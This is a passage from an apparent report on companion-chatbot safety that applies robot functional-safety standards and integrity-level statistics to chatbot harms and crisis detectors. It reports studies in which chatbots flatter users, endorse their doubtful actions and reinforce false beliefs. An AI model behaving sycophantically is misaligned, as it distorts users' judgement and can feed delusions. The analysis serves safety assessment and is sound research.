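The closest thing to a drug trial comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, and the University of Oxford. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) developed a way to adjust how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship with the user. They defined relationship-seeking as the chatbot's humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, talk about itself and interest in the user.

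The dial works on the model's internals. As a language model processes text, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. Kirk and colleagues trained another list of numbers, a steering vector v, that pushes the activations towards relationship-seeking replies. At one layer of the model Llama-3.1-70B, they replaced the activations h with

h + λv

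where λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the chatbot is very warm, at λ = −1 it is cold and formal, and at λ = 0 it behaves as usual. In a check with 297 people, the chatbot's perceived warmth rose in a straight line with λ, and it remained coherent.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, with λ set to one of five values. Kirk and colleagues also randomised whether people discussed emotional matters or politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

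Warmth increased attachment. On scales of 0 to 100, people with a warm chatbot (λ above zero) scored 6.0 points higher than those with a cold one for what Kirk and colleagues call separation distress (sadness that the week's conversations were over), 10.3 points higher for feeling understood, and 5.8 points higher for intending to seek AI companionship in future. But as the novelty wore off, the warm chatbots' lead in how engaging they were fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth.

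Appeal and attachment peaked at about λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1, where people seem to have found the chatbot too warm. A cap on warmth anywhere below the peak would still limit attachment, but a tester could not find the worst case by setting warmth to its maximum, as one might with the force of a robot arm. The median model released in 2025 scored the equivalent of λ = 0.28, below the peak, so making such a model slightly warmer would probably increase attachment.

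λ is specific to one vector in one model, so it can't be a general unit. Kirk and colleagues placed other models on the same scale by having GPT-4.1 assign grades from 1 to 10 to the replies of 100 models to 100 prompts. A certifier could use a similar grade, although two chatbots with the same grade might be warm in quite different ways.

The larger problem is that warmth made no detectable difference over the month to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or to social health (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to make any sizeable average harm or benefit within a month unlikely. Warm chatbots lifted people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.5 points more than cold ones, but the lift shrank over the weeks.

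The topic had more effect than the warmth. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations). Compared with people who had only one conversation, the group discussing emotional matters had stayed about the same, while the group discussing politics had improved. This suggests a missed benefit more than harm, but Kirk and colleagues did not randomise people between one conversation and a month of them.

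Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern known from addiction research. They found it in 23% of participants, and estimated that for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more would show it, a difference of about four percentage points.

The 23% alone is less alarming than it sounds. Wanting rose in about 68% of participants and liking fell in about 41%, so if the two trends were unrelated, about 28% (0.68 × 0.41) would show both by chance. The difference between warm and cold chatbots is more informative, and would be a better basis for a limit if anyone showed that people with this pattern later come to harm.

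Memory had little effect in Kirk and colleagues' trial. It moved people's view of the chatbot slightly towards "friend" but did not affect appeal or health. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Depending on the condition, the chatbot had no information about them, a memory of their earlier conversations, or a profile from a survey. Repeated exposure, not personalisation, accounted for most of the changes in how close people felt to the chatbot and how competent and useful they found it. Personalisation did affect their attitudes to seeking advice and sharing information.

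Time may therefore matter in combination with warmth. Workplace noise limits combine loudness with hours of exposure, and a limit on warmth might need the same form. To set one, researchers would have to randomise both warmth and the number of hours, which none of these trials did.

### Flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency of a chatbot to agree with users and approve of their actions, whether or not approval is deserved. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured it as the share of replies that endorsed the user's action, counting only replies that clearly did or did not endorse it. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In a set of online forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer about half the time.

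Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. Afterwards, those who had used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the others did, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. These differences appeared after a single conversation, so flattery meets the condition of a short delay better than anything else researchers have tried.

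In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues had 804 people read replies to an imagined conflict. They varied whether the reply was sycophantic and, separately, whether its style was warm or machine-like. Style made no significant difference to either outcome, so flattery, rather than warmth, seems to affect how people judge a quarrel. Kirk and colleagues' dial changed warmth and flattery together. Their model's score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, so flattery may account for some of the attachment they attribute to relationship-seeking.

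The effects over weeks are less dramatic. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas over three weeks. By the end, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Their preference for getting advice from friends and family rather than the chatbot was also 0.37 points weaker than the neutral group's.

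Psychologists usually express such differences as d, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. Here d was small, at 0.20 for satisfaction and 0.19 for advice. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person with the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group, felt as well understood by them and showed as much intellectual humility. Three of the four main outcomes showed no significant effect, and the finding on satisfaction came from an exploratory measure. Ibrahim and colleagues also chose dilemmas in which users were considering something unwise, where flattery is likely to do the most damage. Their result is a reason for concern about hundreds of millions of users, but it does not show that three weeks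 of flattery seriously harms an ordinary adult.

Flattery might serve as the dose, since the rate of endorsement is easy to measure and it affects people's judgement quickly. But these trials compared a sycophantic chatbot with non-sycophantic ones, so they don't provide a dose-response curve. No one has assigned people to chatbots that endorse, say, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of doubtful actions, though such a trial would be no harder to run than the existing ones.

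Some approval is also appropriate. If the widower says he is thinking of accepting his sister's invitation, the chatbot should tell him it's a good idea. A limit would have to apply to undeserved approval, and somebody would have to decide which approval is undeserved. Cheng and colleagues relied on a crowd's judgment, which can work for quarrels between flatmates but is less suitable for questions such as whether to leave a marriage.

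A certifier could start without the full curve by setting a relative limit, under which the chatbot may endorse the user no more often than people do on a fixed set of such quarrels. ISO 13482 already lets robot makers set and justify their own limits in a similar way. The market alone is unlikely to limit sycophancy. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels, 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

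### Belief and delusion

No one has run a trial on clinical delusion. In the closest experiment, reported in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule with the help of a chatbot. The default behaviour of a popular chatbot had much the same effect as giving people only evidence that confirmed their guess. Both made participants more confident but brought them no closer to the truth. Being sure of a wrong answer to a puzzle is far from a clinical delusion, but it may be an early part of the same process.

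Bayes' rule shows how the process could continue. Under the rule, new evidence multiplies the odds of a belief by how many times likelier that evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. Suppose the widower gives odds of 1 to 1,000 that his neighbours are spying on him, and thinks the chatbot is three times as likely to agree with him if they are. If it agrees on ten evenings, and he treats each agreement as new evidence, the odds become 3¹⁰ to 1,000, or about 59 to 1. He calculates correctly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot's agreement depends on the facts. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) develops a full model of such spirals and concludes that even an ideally rational user is vulnerable. Such a model shows that the mechanism is possible, but does not measure how often it occurs.

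Delusion also shows that a dose of conversation is hard to fix because the user helps to set it, whereas the force of a robot's arm does not depend on whether the resident liked the previous contact. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a statistical analysis of real chat logs, fitted the data better when it allowed for influence in both directions between user and chatbot. Kirk and colleagues found a milder version of the problem when they simulated users who asked the chatbot to change its manner midway through a conversation. Models that had been given their manner as a written instruction shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model barely moved. Steering gave the researchers a stable dose, but commercial chatbots mostly adapt to the user.

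### Slow effects and missing people

The longest of these trials lasted four weeks. Some harms may take much longer to appear, and the main evidence for these comes from surveys rather than experiments. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports two surveys, about a year apart, of people who used Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey, though the analysis corrects for selective drop-out. The link could also arise because people whose lives were getting worse for other reasons kept using the chatbot more.

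Zhao and colleagues' trial gives another hint that effects may be delayed. Two weeks after it ended, people who had given up AI for a fortnight reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives than the comparison group. Neither difference had been significant at the end of the fortnight, so a test that stopped then would have missed both.

How much people vary in their susceptibility is also unclear. Ibrahim and colleagues found no evidence that flattery had more effect on people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or high trust in AI, and Cheng and colleagues found that their results held across demographic groups and personality types. If so, one limit might work for everyone. But in Fang and colleagues' exploratory analyses, people with stronger tendencies to become attached ended the month lonelier. Those who had used companion chatbots before were more dependent,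 though prior use could be either a cause or a sign of dependence.

This evidence comes mostly from adults on online survey panels who passed attention checks and turned up on schedule. The trials did not set out to recruit children, people in a suicidal crisis or people with psychotic symptoms. The Mainz volunteers had a similar bias, but it probably matters more in these trials. A bruise limit that is somewhat wrong for a ninety-year-old still protects her from the worst injuries, whereas an average effect near zero could hide severe harm to one user in a thousand. In a trial of 2,000 people, that would be two participants, and no statistical test would identify them.

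### How far a trial may go

Researchers can't close this gap by giving vulnerable people a dangerous chatbot. No ethics committee should approve a trial meant to cause a suicidal crisis or a delusion, and researchers running the existing trials removed even mild dangers when they found them. In a pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that the chatbot sometimes made conversations more emotionally intense, so they rewrote its instructions for every group to prevent this. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explained in the preprint of their paper that they had asked about relatively low-stakes conflicts to limit distress. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button for ending a session and reporting harm, which people used only for technical problems. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that the chatbots in the trials were safer than some on the market, so results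 showing no harm apply to the safer kind.

The Mainz researchers avoided injuring anyone by stopping at the onset of pain, which comes before injury and fades when the pressure stops. Psychologists could do the same if they had an early, reversible sign of harm. Separation distress is one of several candidates. It rose with warmth and was linked to behaviour. The 44% of participants who chose to spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the study had reported more distress than the rest (66 points against 36). A growing conviction of being right might also be an early sign of delusion.

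Pain is a better-established warning than these signs because we know that continued pressure causes injury. Nobody has yet shown that people who are sad when the week's conversations end go on to lose their friends. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, separation distress went up while social health stayed the same. This might mean that the distress appears before the harm, as pain does, or that it is harmless. To tell which, researchers would need to follow the same people for a year or more and see whether those with the strongest early signs fare worst.

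Researchers can also learn from taking the chatbot away. A withdrawal trial like Zhao and colleagues' exposes nobody to a new danger, and it can include people who already use chatbots far more than any committee would let a researcher assign. If someone like the widower gave up his companion for a fortnight and began accepting dinner invitations, that would be better evidence of harm than his answers to a loneliness questionnaire. He might instead spend the fortnight alone and miserable, which would also be evidence but would raise its own ethical problem. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the most dependent users probably never entered the trial.

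## Safety integrity levels and the proof of rare failures

A robot maker without an agreed limit for harm can still show how reliably the robot's protections work. When a care-home resident steps too close to the robot bringing her coffee, it should make a protective stop, which ISO defines as an interruption that allows an "orderly cessation of motion for safeguarding purposes". The stop is a safety function, and the maker has to show that it meets a required grade, either a performance level (PL) from a to e under ISO 13849-1 or a safety integrity level (SIL) under the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standards IEC 61508 and IEC 62061.

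The nearest equivalent in a companion chatbot is a detector that recognises a suicidal crisis and directs the user to help. A developer can count how many crises it misses. A detector that misses 5% would not earn SIL 1 on that basis, even though its miss rate falls within the SIL 1 range in the engineers' tables.

### The level a stop needs

The maker settles the required level before designing the stop. An annex to ISO 13849-1 offers a decision tree for this, which ZVEI's *Safety of machinery* (2022), a guide from the German electrical industry's trade association, explains. The tree has three questions:

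- How severe is the harm? S1 means light, reversible injuries, and S2 means severe, irreversible injuries or death.
- How often is someone exposed? F1 means at most a twentieth of the operating time and no more than once every 15 minutes, and F2 means frequent or continuous exposure.
- Can the person avoid the harm? P1 means there is a realistic chance, and P2 means there isn't.

S2, F2 and P2 together require PL e. Changing exposure from F2 to F1, or avoidance from P2 to P1, lowers the required level by one step, so S2 with F1 and P1 requires PL c. S1 with F2 and P2 also requires PL c, and the same two changes lower it to PL a.

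A robot arm's stop function needs performance level (PL) e if the arm is heavy enough to break a resident's hip, works beside her all day and moves too fast for her to avoid. If the maker uses a lighter arm that could only bruise her, PL c is enough. Safer hardware therefore reduces what the maker has to prove about the control system.

ISO 13482 also sets minimum performance levels (PLs) for particular functions. *Safety Requirements for Industrial and Service Robots*, a set of slides by Jacobs from before the 2014 edition, gives the draft values for person carrier robots. A small, slow carrier with one standing passenger needed PL c for its protective stop, and all other carriers needed PL e. The published values may differ.

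The same draft required collision avoidance in the larger carriers to meet PL e, the highest performance level, but according to a footnote, sensing mechanisms might not achieve it. In that case, the maker had to reduce the sensors' limitations as far as reasonably practicable. Recognising a person in sensor data is the part of robot safety most like recognising a crisis in text, and the drafters did not expect every maker to reach PL e for it.

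### What the level means

Each level corresponds to a range of rates for dangerous failures, those that leave the safety function unable to protect anyone. The last column of the table below converts these rates into years for one machine running continuously.

| PL | Dangerous failures per hour | Corresponding SIL | One failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 11 to 38 years |
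| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | below 10⁻⁷ | 3 | over 1,140 years |

Other industries set stricter limits on failure. In the Copenhagen Metro, the doors are SIL 3, but the functions that keep trains apart and control their speed are SIL 4, with fewer than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour (*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In aviation, the most critical systems may fail only about once every billion hours, while those that pose little risk may fail about once every thousand (*Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, 2020).

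Nobody has watched an emergency stop for a thousand years, so engineers calculate the rate from the parts. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, cite a Siemens example with three links: an emergency stop button, a safety controller with its input and output modules, and two contactors (heavy switches) that cut the power. The rates add up:

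9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ + 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour

This is well within the range for PL e. For parts that wear, such as contactors, the calculation starts from the number of operations after which a tenth of a sample has failed dangerously. The contactors' figure also depends on there being two of them and on the controller checking whether each has opened.

Ding and colleagues at Siemens could not complete the same sum for a walking humanoid. If a contactor cuts its power, the robot falls over, possibly onto someone. Its safe state is standing still, which requires its balancing software to keep working, and nobody has established a failure rate for that software. Engineers can assess the light curtain and the safety controller around the robot with established methods, but the complete stop has no PL. The problem is larger for a chatbot, because a language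 model has no parts with known failure rates to add up.

### Faults that have a rate and faults that don't

IFA (2017), a report from the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, separates random hardware failures from systematic faults. No one can predict when a particular contactor will weld shut, for example, but a large batch fails at a steady rate. Systematic faults are in the design from the start. They include wrongly sized parts, logic errors and large numbers of software faults.

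A software fault appears whenever a particular input triggers it, so its frequency depends on how often that input occurs, not on wear. Standards therefore address systematic faults mainly by requiring certain development practices, with more required at higher levels. The current edition of IEC 62061, which IEC (2026) published in March, specifies how independent the verification of software must be.

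This is why a good failure rate does not earn a grade by itself. ZVEI calls the rate necessary for a PL but says the maker must also provide evidence about the system's structure, its ability to detect its own faults and its resistance to shared causes of failure. ABB, which makes industrial control systems, likewise warns in a customer guide that achieving a SIL is "far more than a quantitative exercise". Outside assessors look for this evidence too. According to *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026), they typically review design documents or source code before running experiments.

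Almost all the faults in a crisis detector built on a language model are systematic. Suppose the widower with the companion chatbot writes that he has found a new home for his dog, and the detector fails to flag the message. Unless its output varies at random, it will fail to flag the same words every time, whoever writes them. The 5% miss rate therefore depends partly on which messages people send.

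### What a 5% miss rate amounts to

The bands in the table apply to functions in frequent or continuous demand. For functions needed at most once a year, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, IEC 61508 counts failures per demand instead of per hour. According to Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, SIL 1 allows between 0.01 and 0.1 dangerous failures per demand, SIL 2 allows between 0.001 and 0.01, and each further level is ten times stricter. A detector that misses 5% of crises has 0.05 failures per demand, which falls within the SIL 1 band.

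Suppose, to use invented figures, that ten million people use the chatbot and each has a suicidal crisis once every ten years on average. The service then handles a million crisis conversations a year and misses 50,000 of them, or 137 a day.

For any one user, the same detector fails once in 200 years. If the company counts every hour of those years, the rate is 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, which falls in PL d. If it counts only the hour a day that the widower spends in the app, the rate is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, which falls in PL a. Neither conversion is legitimate, because ISO 13849-1 does not cover low-demand functions, but they show how much a grade can depend on which hours are counted.

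It is unclear whether the chatbot company should count demands on the detector per user or across the whole service. Counted per user, the detector is in low demand; counted across the service, it faces about 114 demands an hour. A large total number of failures does not by itself show that chatbots are less safe than robots. If 100,000 care robots each ran for ten hours a day with a PL d stop, between 37 and 365 of the stops would fail dangerously each year, and each robot would still meet its grade. Integrity levels limit the risk from one safety function, so a regulator responsible for ten million users may reasonably want a cap on the total risk as well.

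A miss also doesn't always lead to a death. A broken stop injures someone only if that person gets in the way before it is repaired, and a user whose crisis goes undetected may still get a sensible reply from the chatbot or a call from his sister. But the miss rate is high for such a severe hazard. In the decision tree, the harm to the widower would be S2, and his nightly conversations would probably count as F2. ZVEI's guide assigns P2 whenever a person cannot perceive the danger, and a user can't tell that a detector has missed his crisis. The tree would therefore require PL e.

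Another way to set the requirement is to start from the harm that people are willing to tolerate. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the formula for functions in low demand:

allowed failures per demand = h / d

where h is the tolerable rate of hazardous events and d is the rate of demands. In the example, d is 0.1 crises per user per year. If society tolerated one missed crisis a year among every 10,000 users, h would be 0.0001 and the detector could miss one crisis in 1,000, fifty times fewer than it does. The formula is simple, but somebody has to choose h, and no regulator or developer has agreed a figure for missed crises.

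Even a detector with an acceptable miss rate would lack the other evidence that a SIL requires, and some of that evidence translates poorly to chatbots. For example, if a part has no backup and less than 60% of its failures are either harmless or detected by the system itself, a structural rule in IEC 62061 bars its use for any SIL, however seldom it fails. In a machine, an unnecessary stop counts as a harmless failure. If false alarms counted as harmless in a chatbot, a developer could raise the detector's percentage by making it interrupt thousands of people who were merely sad.

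### How many clean trials it takes

A developer who can't calculate a failure rate from parts can try to measure it. Let p be the true miss rate. If the detector faces n independent crises, the probability that it catches them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A run of 299 trials without a miss supports a claim that the miss rate is below 1%. Supporting a rate below 10%, the upper limit of the SIL 1 band, takes only 29 clean trials. That few can be run in an afternoon, which is another reason not to award a grade for the miss rate alone.

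A trial with misses supports a weaker claim than its measured miss rate suggests. If a detector misses five crises out of 100, its measured miss rate is 5%, but a detector with a true miss rate of 10% would miss five or fewer about 6% of the time. The trial therefore falls just short of showing, at the usual 95% confidence, that the detector's true miss rate is below the 10% limit for SIL 1.

Robot tests have the same statistical limit. Ding and colleagues cut their humanoid's communication link in four different ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced standstill every time. Twelve trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 22%, at 95% confidence. They present the trials as a demonstration, not as proof of reliability. This limit is one reason robot makers prefer to calculate a robot's failure rate from those of its parts.

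For a function that works continuously, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/t after t hours without a failure. To support a claim that the rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the least demanding limit for PL d, a test needs three million failure-free hours, or 342 years with one robot. The least demanding limit for PL e needs ten times as long.

Two papers from 1993 explain why engineers gave up on proving very low failure rates for software in this way. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered an observer who starts with no view about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for t hours without a failure. On their calculation, the probability that it also survives the next x hours is

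t / (t + x)

After a thousand hours without a failure, the observer should put the chance of another thousand failure-free hours at only 50%. Greater confidence has to come from other evidence, such as knowledge of how the software was built. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and extended it to systems that run several separately written programs to guard against errors in any one of them.

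Both papers concern claims such as 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for aircraft controls, which would take three billion failure-free hours to demonstrate. Crisis detectors are far from that level of reliability. A detector that misses 1% of crises would be a large improvement on the one in the example, and a few hundred trials can test whether a detector achieves that rate.

Chatbots also accumulate exposure quickly. If 50 million people each talk to a chatbot for five minutes a day, about the average in Fang and colleagues' trial, the service logs more than four million hours daily, which exceeds the three million that a PL d claim requires. The difficulty is knowing whether any dangerous failures occurred during those hours.

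**Recognising failures.** When a robot's stop fails in a test, the arm visibly keeps moving, but when a detector misses a crisis, the log shows only an ordinary conversation without a flag. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 involves a crisis and the detector misses 5% of crises. It would then miss one in every 20,000 conversations, and reviewers would have to read about a million conversations to find 50 misses. At two minutes each, that would occupy about twenty people for a year, and they might disagree about which conversations involved a crisis.

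The bound holds only if future crises resemble the ones in the test. Suppose the detector misses 1% of explicit statements and 21% of hints. If a fifth of crises come as hints, the overall miss rate is 5%. If users learn that explicit statements trigger a helpline message and start to hint instead, so that half of all crises come as hints, the rate rises to 11%, which is outside the SIL 1 band even though the software hasn't changed.

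**Trials may not be independent.** All those hours from one day share the same news, season and software version, so they provide little evidence of how the detector performs at Christmas or after a celebrity's suicide. Small tests have this problem too. If a tester writes ten messages and has a language model paraphrase each thirty times, the 300 results may provide little more evidence than ten independent trials, which support only the claim that the miss rate is below 26%.

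An update to the detector, or to the chatbot whose conversations it monitors, may change which crises get missed. Strictly, the count of failure-free trials then returns to zero. A large service can rebuild the count quickly, but it does so by testing the updated system on its users.

### Two detectors with the same blind spot

A second detector is an obvious remedy, and redundancy is what makes the pair of contactors in the Siemens example so reliable. If two detectors each miss 5% of crises and their misses are independent, both miss the same crisis only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. Engineers distrust this calculation because one cause can disable both channels at once. IFA mentions contamination, overheating and short circuits. They call this common-cause failure and write β for the share of each channel's failures that it accounts for. With a miss rate p for each detector, a simple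 approximation is

both miss = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers the failures with a shared cause, and the second covers coincidences.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Crises that both detectors miss | Missed per million crises |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% | 2,500 |
| 10% | 0.70% | 7,025 |
| 50% | 2.56% | 25,625 |
| 100% | 5.00% | 50,000 |

If half the failures have a common cause, about 2.6% of crises get past both detectors, ten times as many as if the detectors failed independently. Ding and colleagues describe the assumption in the 10% row as conservative for the redundant hardware in the Siemens example.

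For two language models, 10% would probably be optimistic, because developers often train them on much the same text and sometimes on labels from the same people. The message itself can also be the common cause. A cheerful remark about rehoming a dog contains few of the words that either detector has learned to associate with suicide. If both detectors catch every explicit statement and miss every remark of this kind, the second catches nothing that the first misses.

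Machine designers have a standard way to justify assuming that redundant channels will rarely fail from the same cause. ISO 13849-1 has a points system covering eight typical countermeasures, and a redundant design must score at least 65 out of 100. No comparable scale exists for language models. Building one would mean deciding, for example, how many points a company earns for buying its second detector from another developer, and nobody has the data to do that.

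One advantage of the high miss rate is that an experiment can show whether the two detectors fail independently. Butler and Finelli objected that no experiment could show this for separately written programs when failures are extremely rare. At a 5% miss rate, a tester could run both detectors on the same 1,000 crises and count the shared misses. There should be two or three if the detectors fail independently, and about 26 if β is one half. A certifier should ask for this count wherever a developer claims credit for a second detector, and it requires no new theory. The result would hold only for the kinds of crisis in the test, a limitation that also applies to testing a single detector.

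### Integrity levels for AI

Existing safety standards provide little support for assigning an integrity level to AI. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reads the software part of IEC 61508 as not recommending AI at SIL 2 or above, because AI can make software harder to understand, predict and test. The relevant entry is headed "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", so it may only concern AI that repairs faults in a running system. In practice, caution extends beyond fault correction. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* reports that railways do not currently use AI for safety-critical tasks such as spotting obstacles on the track, which require a high SIL because lives depend on them.

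*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that AI can have a safety integrity level (SIL) like any other control system. Analysts already treat the control system as a black box when they determine the required level from the consequences of a failure. The argument seems right about the level a function needs, but it doesn't help show that the function has reached that level, because the assessor then examines the system's internals.

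For that second step, *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Diemert et al., 2023) proposes combining the ordinary SIL with a measure of the AI task's complexity, based on how varied its inputs are and how far its outputs are from being fixed. The resulting "AI-SIL" determines how demanding the development and verification must be. On this approach, a crisis detector should be easier to assure than the chatbot it monitors. Both must handle anything a user might type, but the detector only has to answer yes or no. An AI-SIL is useful only if the practices it requires make a language model more reliable, and the proposal leaves open which practices do.

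The international committees are at an early stage. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report numbered TR 5469, covers three ways in which AI and safety functions can meet:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a language model that detects crises;
- a conventional safety function that protects people from equipment under AI control, such as a fixed rule that stops a companion app from sending notifications after midnight;
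- AI as a tool for designing safety functions.

The second arrangement is the easiest to certify because the conventional part can have an ordinary SIL, but no fixed rule can recognise most crises.

TR 5469 gives guidance, not binding requirements, as the certification company Nemko points out. Its planned successor is TS 22440, a technical specification in three parts. ISO/IEC registered the first part, on requirements, as a new project in May 2024. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes the second part as guidance on the same three uses that applies to all types of AI and includes specific details on machine learning. The third part, with examples of application, was still a committee draft in April 2026, when ISO/IEC closed the comment period. A certifier assessing a crisis detector therefore has guidance to consult, but probably no finished AI-specific requirements to apply.

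The general standard, IEC 61508 (*Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*), is also changing. In June 2026, IEC registered the final draft of a new software part for the third edition. Elsewhere, the third edition distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a function requires and the protection against systematic faults that its components achieve, and it introduces requirements on common-cause failures. Both of these changes concern the points where a crisis detector is weakest, although IEC wrote them for electronic safety systems in general.

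### Capability thresholds are a different kind of level

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) suggests that Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels are potentially analogous to SILs. Under such schemes, a developer tests whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as substantially helping someone build a biological weapon. If it does, the developer commits to stronger safeguards.

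A capability threshold does only half of what an integrity level does. Like the severity question in the decision tree, it requires more protection the worse the harm a model could contribute to. An integrity level also specifies how often that protection may fail. A developer can announce that a model has crossed a threshold and that safeguards are in place without stating whether they fail once in ten attempts or once in ten thousand. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* proposes industry standards for the particular hazards within these levels, similar to the integrity levels that carmakers use, but notes that safety engineers have long had reservations about SILs.

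Capability thresholds are a particularly poor guide to the psychological hazards of chatbots. A model without dangerous expertise can still miss a hint about suicide or agree with a delusion, and a more capable model may well be better at detecting the hint. A company could run its companion app on an old, weak model that crosses no threshold, and that model might miss more crises than a powerful model that triggers every safeguard.

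## Design measures for behaviour that cannot be fully specified

A robot engineer would question a product that relies heavily on a detector that misses one crisis in twenty. Under ISO 13482, the maker first tries to remove a hazard and only then adds a safeguard to catch it. If the robot's behaviour can't be predicted, the maker also sets limits that hold regardless of the robot's decisions. Chatbot companies could adopt both practices, but both are harder to apply to conversation.

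### Design first, safeguards second, warnings last

The standard applies the same three steps to most hazards, including those of battery charging. The maker first shapes the plugs so that nobody can touch a live part by accident, then adds safeguards, such as a charger that supplies no power until the robot docks. Finally, the handbook covers any remaining risk. ISO calls inherently safe design "the first and most important step". For example, a plug with no exposed metal stays safe even when the charger's electronics fail and the owner has lost the handbook.

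Common measures for companion chatbots fit the same order, though some fit awkwardly.

| Tier | Measures | What they depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | No simulated romance for minors; no notifications that call the user back; a less relationship-seeking manner; training against harmful replies | The feature stays out, or the training holds |
| Protective measures | Crisis detectors; session limits; referral to a helpline; alerts to a relative | The system notices the problem in time |
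| Information for use | Disclaimers; reminders that the chatbot is not human; suggestions to take a break | The user reads them and acts on them |

Training is the hardest measure to place. It belongs in the first tier because it changes the model itself, but it only makes a bad reply less likely. Even a ban on simulated romance may depend on training, because a model that helps with homework can also play a romantic partner if someone words the request cleverly enough. Leaving out notifications is more like the plug, since an app can't send a message for which it has no code. Referral is also hard to place, because a safeguard triggers it but it is only advice, and the user still has to act on it.

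Much of current practice falls in the lower two tiers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes safeguards for users in distress, including pointing people to helplines, suggesting breaks after long use and alerting a person the user has chosen. The company also trains the model to respond with care and to refuse instructions for self-harm, which belongs in the first tier on a generous reading. None of these measures removes a feature that draws a lonely user back every night. The page announces one crisis feature, so it does not cover everything OpenAI does. But *Recommendations for Mental Health Chatbot Conversations*, a review of published advice, has a similar balance. It recommends naming a trusted person for emergencies, making helpline numbers easy to find and considering when to limit use.

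Companies may resist the first tier because it can make the product worse. A robot with a lighter arm can still deliver coffee, but many users would find an AI companion worse without memory or warmth. The three-step order works best when the maker can remove the hazard and keep the function, and in a companion the same features contribute to both. This overlap may be smaller than companies fear. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warmth increased attachment but made no detectable difference to emotional health over a month, so users might lose little from a cooler manner.

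It would not remove the hazard either. People disclosed a great deal in all versions of that trial, and on average they rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68.2 out of 100. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) found that people expressed dependency after telling a companion about their problems and receiving support. A fairly formal chatbot that answers every disclosure helpfully could still lead to dependency in this way.

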